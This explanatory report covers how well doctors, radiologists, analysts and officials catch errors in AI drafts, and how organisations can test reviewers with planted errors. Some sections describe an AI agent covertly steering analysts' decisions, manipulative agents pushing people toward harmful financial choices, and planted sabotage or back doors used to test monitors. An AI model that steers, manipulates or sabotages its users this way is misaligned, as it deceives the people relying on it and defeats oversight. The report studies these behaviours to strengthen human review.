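Twenty doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed about two-thirds of the errors. That experiment comes closest to an approver's ordinary work, but it was small and didn't test how well doctors check replies written by a person. Studies of radiologists and data analysts answer some of the questions it leaves open. One of these studies also shows that an AI system can steer an expert's decisions without making an error the expert could catch.

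### Replies to patients

Primary care doctors in the United States receive almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day, and many health systems now have an AI model draft the replies. Joshua Biro of MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Baltimore-Washington area, and his colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Each of 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which were faulty. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describe the four faults:

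- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency treatment

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* counted an error as caught if the physician's edits removed it before the reply was "sent". Under this rule, a physician who noticed the typing error but thought it harmless was counted as missing it, as was one who left the text alone but would have phoned the child's parents in real life.

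Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician dealt with all four. That physician may have been unusually careful, but if every physician had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four.

Some physicians probably approved drafts without reading them closely, since seven to nine people (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. But 13 to 15 people missed each error, so four to eight must have edited the draft and left the error in. Those physicians had probably read at least part of the text.

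In a survey afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 15 agreed that they were safe to use. Nineteen physicians had sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent one. They may have meant that the drafts were safe if a physician checked them, but their own checking had let most of the errors through.

The sample is too small to give a precise miss rate. For 13 misses out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 82%, and for 15 out of 20 it runs from 53% to 89%. The study therefore can't show that the ketoacidosis was harder to catch than the typing error. The intervals also don't account for the choice of errors, and a different four errors might have given a very different result.

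The physicians knew they were in a study and had no real patients waiting for an answer, which could have made them more or less careful than usual. Errors were also common, appearing in 4 of the 18 drafts (22%). By comparison, Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* found that 7.7% of the replies GPT-4 drafted for 100 invented cancer patients would have been unsafe to send unedited. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, physicians in an ordinary clinic would do worse than those in Biro's study.

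Clinicians in real clinics have often ignored AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including three live trials in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these trials, they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Errors in unused drafts can't harm patients, but these trials used GPT-4, which is now well behind the best models, and clinicians will probably use more of the drafts as the drafts improve.

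Physicians sometimes catch the kind of fault that most of Biro's participants missed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician replaced it with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

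### Visit notes and radiology reports

MedStar also tested *AI scribes*, which listen to a medical appointment and write the note for the patient's record. Two physicians each acted out 11 real outpatient conversations from scripts, with a researcher playing the patient, while two AI scribes listened. The scribes produced 44 draft notes, and the physicians spent almost four and a half minutes editing each one. The researchers found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, and omissions were the most common type.

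A script helps researchers find omissions because it records everything the note should cover. However, Biro and Ratwani do not say whether the 127 errors were in the notes before or after the physicians edited them, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate from that figure. It does suggest that a test with only false statements would leave out the errors that people approving such notes most need to catch.

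Radiologists did much better than Biro's physicians when their only job was to find errors. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers inserted up to seven errors into radiology reports. Two of four radiologists read each report without knowing how many errors it contained. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two inserted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. If the average number of inserted errors in each group was the midpoint of its range, these figures equal 87%, 77% and 70% of the inserted errors. The true detection rates could be lower, because some of the logged errors may not have been the inserted ones. The radiologists rarely raised false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of clean reports.

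The radiologists were looking for errors and did not have to approve anything, so these results measure their ability to find errors. The results also show that testers can badly misjudge how serious their planted errors are. The researchers meant every inserted error to matter clinically, but the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant.

Following a wrong suggestion is a slightly different failure from missing an error in a finished text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each came with a rating that the radiologists thought an AI system had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

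| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the right suggestions presumably helped. Radiologists working without suggestions would probably have scored in between.

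### Decisions with two defensible answers

An AI system can also influence an expert's decisions without making an error. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data analysis, to evaluate a farm advisory service for a fictional cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand the service or stop it.

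The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure a farm's productivity by its crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

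The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have done so 50% of the time, because the coin was as likely to pick the option they preferred as the other one. Suppose the agent settles a share *a* of the decisions, and the analysts make the rest without regard to its preference:

*a* + (1 − *a*) ÷ 2 = 0.86

This gives an *a* of 0.72, so the agent settled about 72% of the decisions. The analysts may have accepted its arguments on their merits or simply gone along with them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

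A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent would favour. This preference had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. If it holds up, an approver who examines only the final recommendation may be too late, because the choice of method has already largely determined it.

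When the analysts explained their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so analysts who agreed with the agent had not missed an error. A detection rate therefore cannot measure this kind of influence. An approver could catch every wrong figure in the library's budget memo and still accept the AI's choice to judge branches by cost per visit, even though cost per resident would have been just as reasonable and would have saved a different branch.

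The analysts may even have done better work with the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to. The 55% is therefore six people, and the group may have differed in many ways from those who used AI.

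The main result is much stronger than that comparison because of the coin flips. But the sample was small, the cooperative was fictional, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. The analysts also had less at stake than they would in their own jobs.

People also follow AI agents towards options that are worse for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people discussed decisions with an AI agent, which in some cases was secretly trying to steer them towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, people switched to the harmful option in about 60% of cases with a manipulative agent and 28% with a neutral one, which is a baseline for how often decisions got worse without manipulation. These cases are more like missed errors, because one option was clearly worse.

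### Whether it matters that an AI wrote the draft

The 20 physicians in Biro's study caught about a third of the errors. All of them checked AI drafts, so the study cannot show whether AI authorship made any difference. They might have caught only a third in replies drafted by a colleague, since journal referees typically catch no more than that in papers written by people.

Other studies have comparison groups, but they answer different questions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked something that wasn't there. This design can show whether the AI's mistakes mislead a reader, but not whether the same mistakes from a colleague would. The study of replies to cancer patients compared replies doctors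 wrote from scratch with AI drafts they edited. The edited replies were closer in content to the AI drafts, which suggests that the drafts influenced the doctors, but not that the doctors missed more errors.

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. But the study had no seeded errors, and the two sets of reports probably contained different mistakes, so the similar acceptance rates do not show that readers checked both equally well.

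To find out whether people check AI drafts less carefully, a tester could give all reviewers the same drafts with the same planted errors, telling half that an AI wrote the drafts and half that a colleague did. This would test only the effect of the label. Testing the effect of AI prose would require some drafts written by an AI and others by a person, with equivalent errors in both.

Either experiment would have to be much larger than Biro's. Suppose physicians catch 33% of errors in AI drafts and 50% in a colleague's. Detecting that difference takes 128 errors per group, by the formula given earlier. If each physician reviews drafts containing four errors, and each physician's results are as strongly correlated with one another as each BMJ referee's were, the design effect is 1.36 and each group needs about 44 physicians.

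### Why people miss errors in AI drafts

Researchers usually suggest four causes of missed errors: trust, fluent writing, lack of time, and seeing the AI's answer first. The evidence for each is weaker than people often claim.

People may come to trust AI drafts because most of them are correct. Biro and colleagues thought their physicians might have become less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no error, and Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct ratings to build trust. But neither study had a group that saw errors from the start, so neither can show that the correct output caused the misses. Reducing people's trust may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

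Fluent writing may make a draft seem more accurate than it is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as signs that an answer was correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but notes that none of the clinical studies it found had tested it directly. Fluency also doesn't explain all of Biro's results, because at least 13 physicians sent a draft with a misspelt medicine, which is a flaw in the writing itself.

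Lack of time is the most obvious explanation for missed errors in a real clinic, where primary care doctors spend more than half their day on messages and records. Biro and Ratwani note that overworked people are more likely to rely too heavily on automation. But none of the experiments described here gave one group less time than another. A study could easily test this, for example by giving half the physicians 18 messages in an hour and the other half the same messages in a morning.

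An approver who reads the AI's answer first may find it hard to think of another. If a draft attributes a child's vomiting to a stomach virus, the physician has to set that explanation aside before considering diabetes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's, but the 86% trial suggests this may not be enough. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched about 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. A finished draft may be less persuasive than an agent that can argue back, so recording a view first might protect an approver better than it protected the analysts.

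People are also bad at reporting this kind of influence. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. An organisation that wants to know why its approvers miss errors will therefore learn more by varying the conditions they review under than by asking the approvers.

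### People these experiments did not test

Most of the people in these experiments were specialists checking work in their own field. None of the studies tested executives, ministers or legislators, who often approve documents on subjects they have never worked in. Their staff usually read the draft first, which might catch more errors but might also give the final approvers a reason not to check it themselves. Applying the physicians' miss rate to a minister signing an AI-drafted letter would be a guess.

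The AI companies have not filled this gap, although they depend heavily on people approving AI work. Pistillo and colleagues report that their organisation, Apollo Research, planted faults in records of real work by AI agents to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of November 2026, they knew of nobody who had run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. By then, AI was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and the company had acknowledged that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

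## How repeated testing changes reviewers

An approver who learns that last week's draft contained a planted error will probably read this week's more carefully. Regular seeding may therefore improve review as well as measure it, as Weinberg hoped when he proposed planting bugs in programs. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, and it suggests that tests make people more alert for a few weeks, mainly to the kinds of error they were tested on.

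### Artificial signals and practice with failures

In the 1960s, psychologists began adding artificial signals to tasks in which people watched for rare faults over long sessions. In many of these experiments, people detected more of the real signals. This is probably partly because people who see more signals require less evidence before they report one, so they may also raise more false alarms.

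An office would find it hard to plant errors as often as these experiments did. In one of them, real signals made up 2% of the items and artificial ones 8%. At that rate, an office would have to plant errors in 16 of the 200 drafts an approver signs each week.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system missed, while the others were only warned that this could happen. The first group was later better at noticing faults when no alarm sounded, but no better at resisting a wrong diagnosis, although a modest benefit might not have shown up with so few participants. The result suggests that planting omissions in AI drafts may teach approvers to look for missing content without making them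 more skeptical of what the drafts say.

*Misuse of automation*, a related experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, found that a system's failures affected people's later behaviour more than its successes did. This is encouraging, because clean drafts greatly outnumber seeded ones in any realistic programme. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following an automated system's mistakes. It also reports that people check a system less when other tasks compete for their attention. If so, a shorter queue might help approvers more than regular tests would.

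### Simulated phishing emails

Simulated phishing emails are the best-measured case of employers repeatedly testing their own staff. The employer sends a fake message designed to get people to click a link or enter a password, and those who do usually see a page of advice straight away.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed 19,789 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system through eight monthly phishing tests. The employer randomly assigned each employee to see one of four kinds of advice page after clicking, or only an error message as a control. Employees assigned to advice pages fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. The wording of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about their Outlook password,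 while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy.

Few people read the advice. More than half of the visits to the page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of all visits.

The control group received the same fake emails, so the trial measured the effect of the advice, not the testing. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. A constant 10% chance of clicking each month would produce almost the same figure (57%). However, the emails varied too much in difficulty for the trial to show whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones.

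A smaller trial found a larger effect. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company. Employees failed a test if they entered their details. The researchers did not tell the control group about failures, and of the 127 people in that group who failed at least once, about ten failed all three tests. In a group that saw a training page after each failure, one of the 151 people who failed at least once failed all three. In another group, people who failed received only a warning, copied to their manager, that a second failure would mean compulsory training, and two of the 136 who failed at least once failed all three.

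A warning with no advice worked about as well as training, so Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from the reminder. In interviews, even people who had failed repeatedly knew how to recognise a phishing email. They said they had been busy or had not been thinking about phishing.

The two trials are compatible if reminders wear off. Earlier research found that the effect of a phishing exercise lasted roughly 10 to 30 days, and the Swiss company's tests came closer together than San Diego's. An office that plants errors every week may therefore keep its approvers alert throughout the programme. But if it stops after three months, its approvers will become less careful, and its results will overstate how much they catch from then on.

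Testing might also make some people less careful. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one round had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimated that clicking and then being shown an advice page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

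Hydari and colleagues suggest that showing people a friendly page with no consequences after they click in a phishing test teaches them that clicking is safe, and that more frequent tests could make this worse. Their study did not assign clicks at random, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for differences between people. The San Diego trial randomly assigned its advice pages, which helped slightly. An office can reasonably tell approvers about the errors they missed, but should not expect the explanation alone to change much.

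### Learning the tests

Companies that pay online workers to label images or text often mix in test questions with known answers. If the companies reuse these questions, workers can recognise them or learn about them from each other, then answer those carefully and guess the rest.

An office can easily run into the same problem. One that plants an error a week for each of 20 approvers needs about 1,000 errors a year. If it has written only 50, each will appear about 20 times. The phishing programme described in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) shows one way to avoid such repetition. Over 12 months and more than 13,000 emails, it never sent anyone the same template twice, limited each person to ten tests, and varied the time of the month.

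Using new errors doesn't help much if they are all of one type. An approver who expects wrong totals will add up every column and may give less thought to whether the recommendation makes sense. The students who searched pictures containing extra planted targets improved mainly at finding real targets that looked like the planted ones. But repetition does not always make a type of error easier to catch. In the university phishing data, a click raised the chance of another by 4 points when the next email used none of the same persuasive tactics, and by 11 points when it used all the same ones. People who are weak at catching one type of error may stay weak at it.

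People can also come to think that every hazard is a test. One Swiss employee who had fallen for two of the three fake emails said they had never received a real phishing email at work. Others thought the training page was a security system that had just protected them. An approver who knows that a custodian removes planted errors could start to assume that someone will catch whatever they miss. The custodian can counter this by telling approvers how many of the errors they caught were original rather than planted.

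### Easy errors as a distraction

Planting easy errors could in theory draw reviewers away from serious ones. Luippold (2009) tested this in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* by asking 76 auditors to look for errors in a fictitious company's accounts. The company had understated its staff costs by about $450,000, just enough to meet its profit forecast. In half of the cases, the accounts also contained two easy errors in the values of equipment and goodwill. Half of the auditors also read that an inexperienced employee had taken over the records for those assets, which made that area look risky.

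Luippold's main measure was a score from 0 to 1 for each of the 76 auditors. Those who missed the serious error scored 0, and those who found it scored lower the more false suspicions they listed. The table shows a simpler, supplementary result, the share of auditors who found the error. This share excludes auditors with five or more false suspicions, because anyone who suspects enough accounts will eventually name the right one.

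| | No easy errors | Two easy errors |
|---|---|---|
| No area described as risky | 29% found the serious error | 29% |
| Asset records described as risky | 7% | 44% |

The easy errors did not distract auditors from the serious one. When the background information also pointed to the accounts with the easy errors, auditors who found those errors may have become suspicious of the rest. Auditors directed to an area that turned out to be clean did worst. Each group in the table had only 15 to 17 people, so the 7% is a single auditor. With all 76 auditors included, the bottom row becomes 24% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the main measure, the same two groups averaged 0.04 and 0.27, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

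The result is still a reason not to tell approvers which errors to expect. If a manager announces that AI drafts have been inventing citations, approvers may check the citations, find nothing wrong and read the rest less carefully.

### What penalties do

In the Swiss trial, warnings that carried a mild threat reduced repeated failures, at least over six weeks. Each warning was also a reminder, so the threat itself may not have been responsible. The company also promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email, but they reported no more emails than the control group. Several said in interviews that reporting phishing was part of their job.

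Harsher penalties are riskier in document review because approvers can protect themselves by objecting to more drafts. Suppose an approver catches 60% of seeded errors and rejects 5% of clean controls. The office then starts recording misses in appraisals, and the rates rise to 75% and 15%. Sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.90 to 1.71, even though the approver catches more errors. If the approver reviews 200 drafts a week and 196 are sound, they now send back about 29 sound drafts a week instead of about 10.

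Penalizing false alarms as well would remove this incentive, but approvers might then keep quiet about doubts they can't prove, which are often the ones worth discussing.

Individual scores are also too imprecise to justify most penalties. Suppose 20 equally good approvers each receive 12 seeded errors in a year, and each has a 60% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one approver will catch four or fewer is about 70%, and a manager who disciplined that person would be punishing bad luck. A team of ten would have 120 results, enough to estimate its detection rate to within about nine percentage points, though the margin would be somewhat wider if its members differ a lot.

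Reporting by team also gives each approver less reason to hunt for tests or flag defensively. But a team's average can hide one person who catches nothing. As a compromise, the custodian can give approvers their own results privately and give managers only the team's results. The office can make an exception for someone who misses several reading checks in a row, if it announces this rule in advance. The phishing trials did not compare individual with team reporting, so the case for team results rests on this arithmetic and the likely incentives.

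Penalties may also increase resentment. Lain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which phishing tests strained relations between staff and management. Most of their own interviewees approved of the tests, but only 25 of about 200 people invited agreed to be interviewed, and the company had run such tests for years. San Diego's health system told staff that their results would not affect their employment. Lain and colleagues also suggest replacing surprise tests with announced drills, much as fire drills came to be scheduled. A drill could remind approvers what errors look like without deceiving them, but it could not measure how they normally work.

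### Signs of distortion in the results

| Distortion | Sign in the data | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers learn the usual plants | They catch more seeded errors of familiar types, but no more new types or original errors | Retire used errors and hold some types in reserve |
| Defensive flagging | They reject more clean controls and give vaguer reasons | Report false alarms beside catches, and stop penalising single misses |
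| Brief alertness after a test | Catches bunch in the weeks after an approver learns of a test | Vary the intervals, and report the detection rate by time since the last test |
| Attention drawn to one area | Detection falls for types of error that a recent warning did not mention | Keep warnings general and spread errors across the draft |
| Reliance on the custodian | Approvers catch fewer original errors after seeding begins | Tell them how many original errors got past them |
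| Resentment | Complaints and "suspected test" reports rise, while voluntary comments fall | Ask approvers what they object to, and plant fewer errors |

Approvers who are tested repeatedly may learn only to catch the seeded errors, so a rising detection rate for those errors does not by itself show that review has improved. Tracking the coincident-failure ratio proposed by Ghanem over time can help reveal this problem. Suppose approvers at first miss 60% of the AI's own errors and 40% of the seeded ones, a ratio of 1.5. A year later they still miss 60% of the AI's errors but only 20% of the seeded ones, so the ratio has doubled to 3.

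The most direct test of whether seeding improves review would be to introduce it in randomly chosen teams and compare how many original errors remain in the drafts that teams with and without seeding approve. When errors are rare, this test requires rechecking many drafts. If 2% of drafts contain an error and seeding raises the share that approvers catch from 40% to 60%, the share of drafts that go out with an error falls from 1.2% to 0.8%. Detecting that difference reliably would require rechecking about 9,700 drafts from each group.

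Reserving some types of error allows a test that takes less work. The tester might plant wrong totals and invented citations all year, but dropped conditions only in the first and last months. If approvers catch 50% of the dropped conditions at the start and 70% at the end, they have probably become better at finding more than the types of error planted all year. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 91 dropped conditions in each month, by the formula used earlier for comparing two teams. The tester should randomly divide a single pool of dropped conditions between the two months, because harder errors in one month could hide an improvement or make one appear where there was none.

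## A testing plan for officials and executives who approve AI drafts

Several recent proposals would use planted errors to test the people who approve AI output, but none explains how to test a minister, a senior official or a chief executive. The mildest comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. *Human review*, part of the ICO's AI audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful, but only as an option to consider. The regulator expects more routine measures, such as logging each time a reviewer overrides the AI, keeping caseloads manageable and reporting test results to senior management.

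Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want a US government centre to set reporting standards for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. They propose two measures based on planted errors. The first is the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The second is the share of seeded flawed proposals that people override when an agent asks them to authorise a major decision, such as releasing a model. Neither figure exists yet for human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

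The share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and human reviewers may be a poor measure of the reviewers. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. If a tester plants flaws across all the agents' work, hardly any will reach a person, so the result will mostly measure the monitors. To test the reviewers, the tester has to plant flaws among the 50 records they review.

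The override measure does test people, as long as the tester includes sound proposals as controls. But major decisions are rare, so a company might seed only three flawed proposals in a year. Even if its managers override all three, the evidence is weak, because managers who miss 63% of such flaws would still catch three in a row about one time in 20.

Ghanem (July 2026) recommends regularly measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch without AI help, with flawless items as controls. Ghanem also recommends comparing how often reviewers override the AI with how often it is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrides an imperfect system is not reviewing. That inference is reliable only over many drafts. If 2% of drafts contain an error, an official who reviews 200 a year and catches half of the errors still has a 13% chance of catching none that year.

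*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled environment and counting how often the company's oversight catches it. It also suggests tracking how many defects are found in AI-generated work that received different amounts of review. The second method needs no planted errors, but organisations usually review their riskiest work most closely, so heavily reviewed work could contain more defects even if the review helps.

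### Legal duties

A seeded-error test could help an organisation show that people, not its software, make its decisions, though neither British data protection law nor the EU's AI Act appears to require one.

British law requires extra safeguards when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and is made with "no meaningful human involvement". A letter refusing someone housing support could fall under this rule, but a budget memo would not, because it doesn't decide anything about a particular person. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the law enforcement version of the rule, has used the same wording since 5 February 2026.

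*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance from March, explains what would count as meaningful human involvement. For every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, a person has to review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. A companion chapter, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), tells organisations to monitor what happens when people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Neither chapter tells organisations to test their reviewers.

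These expectations may change. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, and on 13 November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice. The draft's introduction, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says the guidance will be a basis for that code.

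Regulators have reason to want better evidence than organisations' own accounts. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 67% reported significant checking. In recruitment, however, the ICO found that many employers described their software as supporting decisions when often no human was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiter who reads every candidate's answers as well as the AI's scores. A reading check planted among the answers would help to show whether the recruiter reads them.

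A poor result could have legal consequences. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's earlier view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. If a ministry finds that its officials open only half of the refusal letters they approve, it might have to treat those refusals as automated decisions. It would then have to explain them to applicants and let applicants comment, obtain a human review and contest the result. The ministry should ask its lawyers about this before the test.

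Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London councils, describes an Austrian case in which the court looked at staff training, routine scrutiny, record keeping and the right to an independent review. A good detection rate could support evidence on these points but not replace it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Ghanem adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene or stop it, and that the Act requires measures to keep them aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Neither account mentions a duty to measure how many errors these people catch.

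### A year's plan for a ministry

Suppose a housing ministry has 20 senior officials who each approve 200 AI drafts a year. The drafts are letters to applicants, briefings for ministers and spending proposals.

The ministry first writes down that it wants to know whether officials, in their ordinary work, catch errors that would change a decision. In a pilot, careful colleagues catch 70% of the errors the ministry plans to plant. Before testing the officials, the ministry also writes down that it will change how it approves drafts if their rate is clearly below 50%.

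It then chooses documents that it can hold for a day without harming anyone, which rules out emergency instructions, sworn statements and anything that takes effect when signed. The tester invents applicants for letters but has to alter the real draft for briefings and spending proposals. The tester picks drafts at random within each type and reports the results for each type separately, because an official may read spending proposals closely but barely look at letters.

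Each seeded draft contains one major error of a kind the ministry has already found in its AI drafts, such as an outdated income limit, a dropped condition or a source that doesn't support the claim. In half of these drafts, the tester adds a reading check further down the same page.

Planting errors in 5% of the drafts gives each official ten tests a year, or 200 across the ministry. If 2% of drafts already contain an error, seeding raises the share with an error to about 7%, which could make officials somewhat more alert. A lower rate would disturb their work less but produce even fewer results.

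The officials know that tests will happen during the year, but only the tester, the custodian and the custodian's deputy know which drafts contain planted errors. The private secretaries who sort officials' papers should not know, because they might warn their superiors out of loyalty. Ghanem advises treating test items as sensitive and replacing them regularly. The ministry also has to keep the register and the unaltered drafts out of any folder its AI assistant can search, or the assistant might reveal the test.

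The custodian removes the errors using the register and holding queue described earlier. Ministries need extra care because their drafts circulate widely before anyone signs them. Press officers write announcements from these drafts, and other ministries receive copies for comment. The tester should therefore plant the error only in the official's copy, after consultation has ended. If the official works on paper, the custodian also has to collect the printed copy.

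An error counts as caught if an official explains or corrects it. Two people score the responses without seeing the officials' names. The tester separately counts the errors that would have left the ministry. To measure false alarms, the tester selects 200 unseeded drafts of the same types and has a specialist check every objection that officials raised. If the specialist also rechecks these drafts in full, the ministry learns how many errors already in them the officials missed.

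The head of the ministry receives the pooled detection rate with its interval, the results for each type of document, the false-alarm rate and the number of aborted or suspected tests. Officials see their own results privately. Before it knows the pooled figures, the ministry should promise to publish them, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, organisations with strong results may share them selectively.

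Suppose the officials catch 84 of the 200 major errors, or 42%, with an interval of 35% to 49%. This is below the ministry's threshold, so the ministry has to act. The officials also caught 60 of the 100 reading checks. Under the model described earlier, they read about 60% of the passages and caught about 70% of the major errors in what they read. The pilot readers did no better, so training would achieve little. The ministry could instead send fewer drafts to senior officials, shorten the drafts or set aside time for reading them.

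If the officials had instead caught 95 of the 100 reading checks, they would have read nearly everything but caught only about 44% of the major errors in it. Training, or a second approver who knows the subject better, would then make more sense.

The ministry could also stop presenting the decisions in its letters as human ones. Shoosmiths explains that the 2025 reform lets public bodies automate more decisions if they provide the legal safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records. An applicant may be better off with an openly automated decision and a careful human review on request than with a signature from someone who didn't read the letter. Whatever the ministry changes, it should repeat the test the following year with new errors.

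### Ten tests a year

The ministry's 200 results are enough to judge its approval process, but ten are too few to judge one official. If an official catches five out of ten planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate is about 24% to 76%. Even a perfect score leaves a lot of doubt, because someone who misses 26% of such errors would still catch ten in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate of 10% with the same confidence, an official would have to catch 29 in a row, which would take nearly three years.

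Pooling narrows the interval but can hide important differences. The table assumes that officials catch half of the errors.

| Results pooled | Tests | 95% interval | What the average can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, one year | 10 | 24% to 76% | Differences between types of document |
| One official, five years | 50 | 37% to 63% | Improvement or decline |
| 20 officials, one year | 200 | 43% to 57% | Officials who catch almost nothing |

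An official who catches 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2 planted errors over five years has the same total as one who catches 5 every year, but the first official is getting worse. By the end of the five years, the AI system will also have changed several times, and the official may have moved to another job.

Pooling results across people can hide even more. If ten officials each catch nine of ten errors and another ten each catch one, the ministry's average is 50%. The ministry can show this split without naming anyone by publishing how many officials got each score. If all 20 officials had a 50% chance of catching each error, there would be only about a 2% chance that two or more of them would catch one or none.

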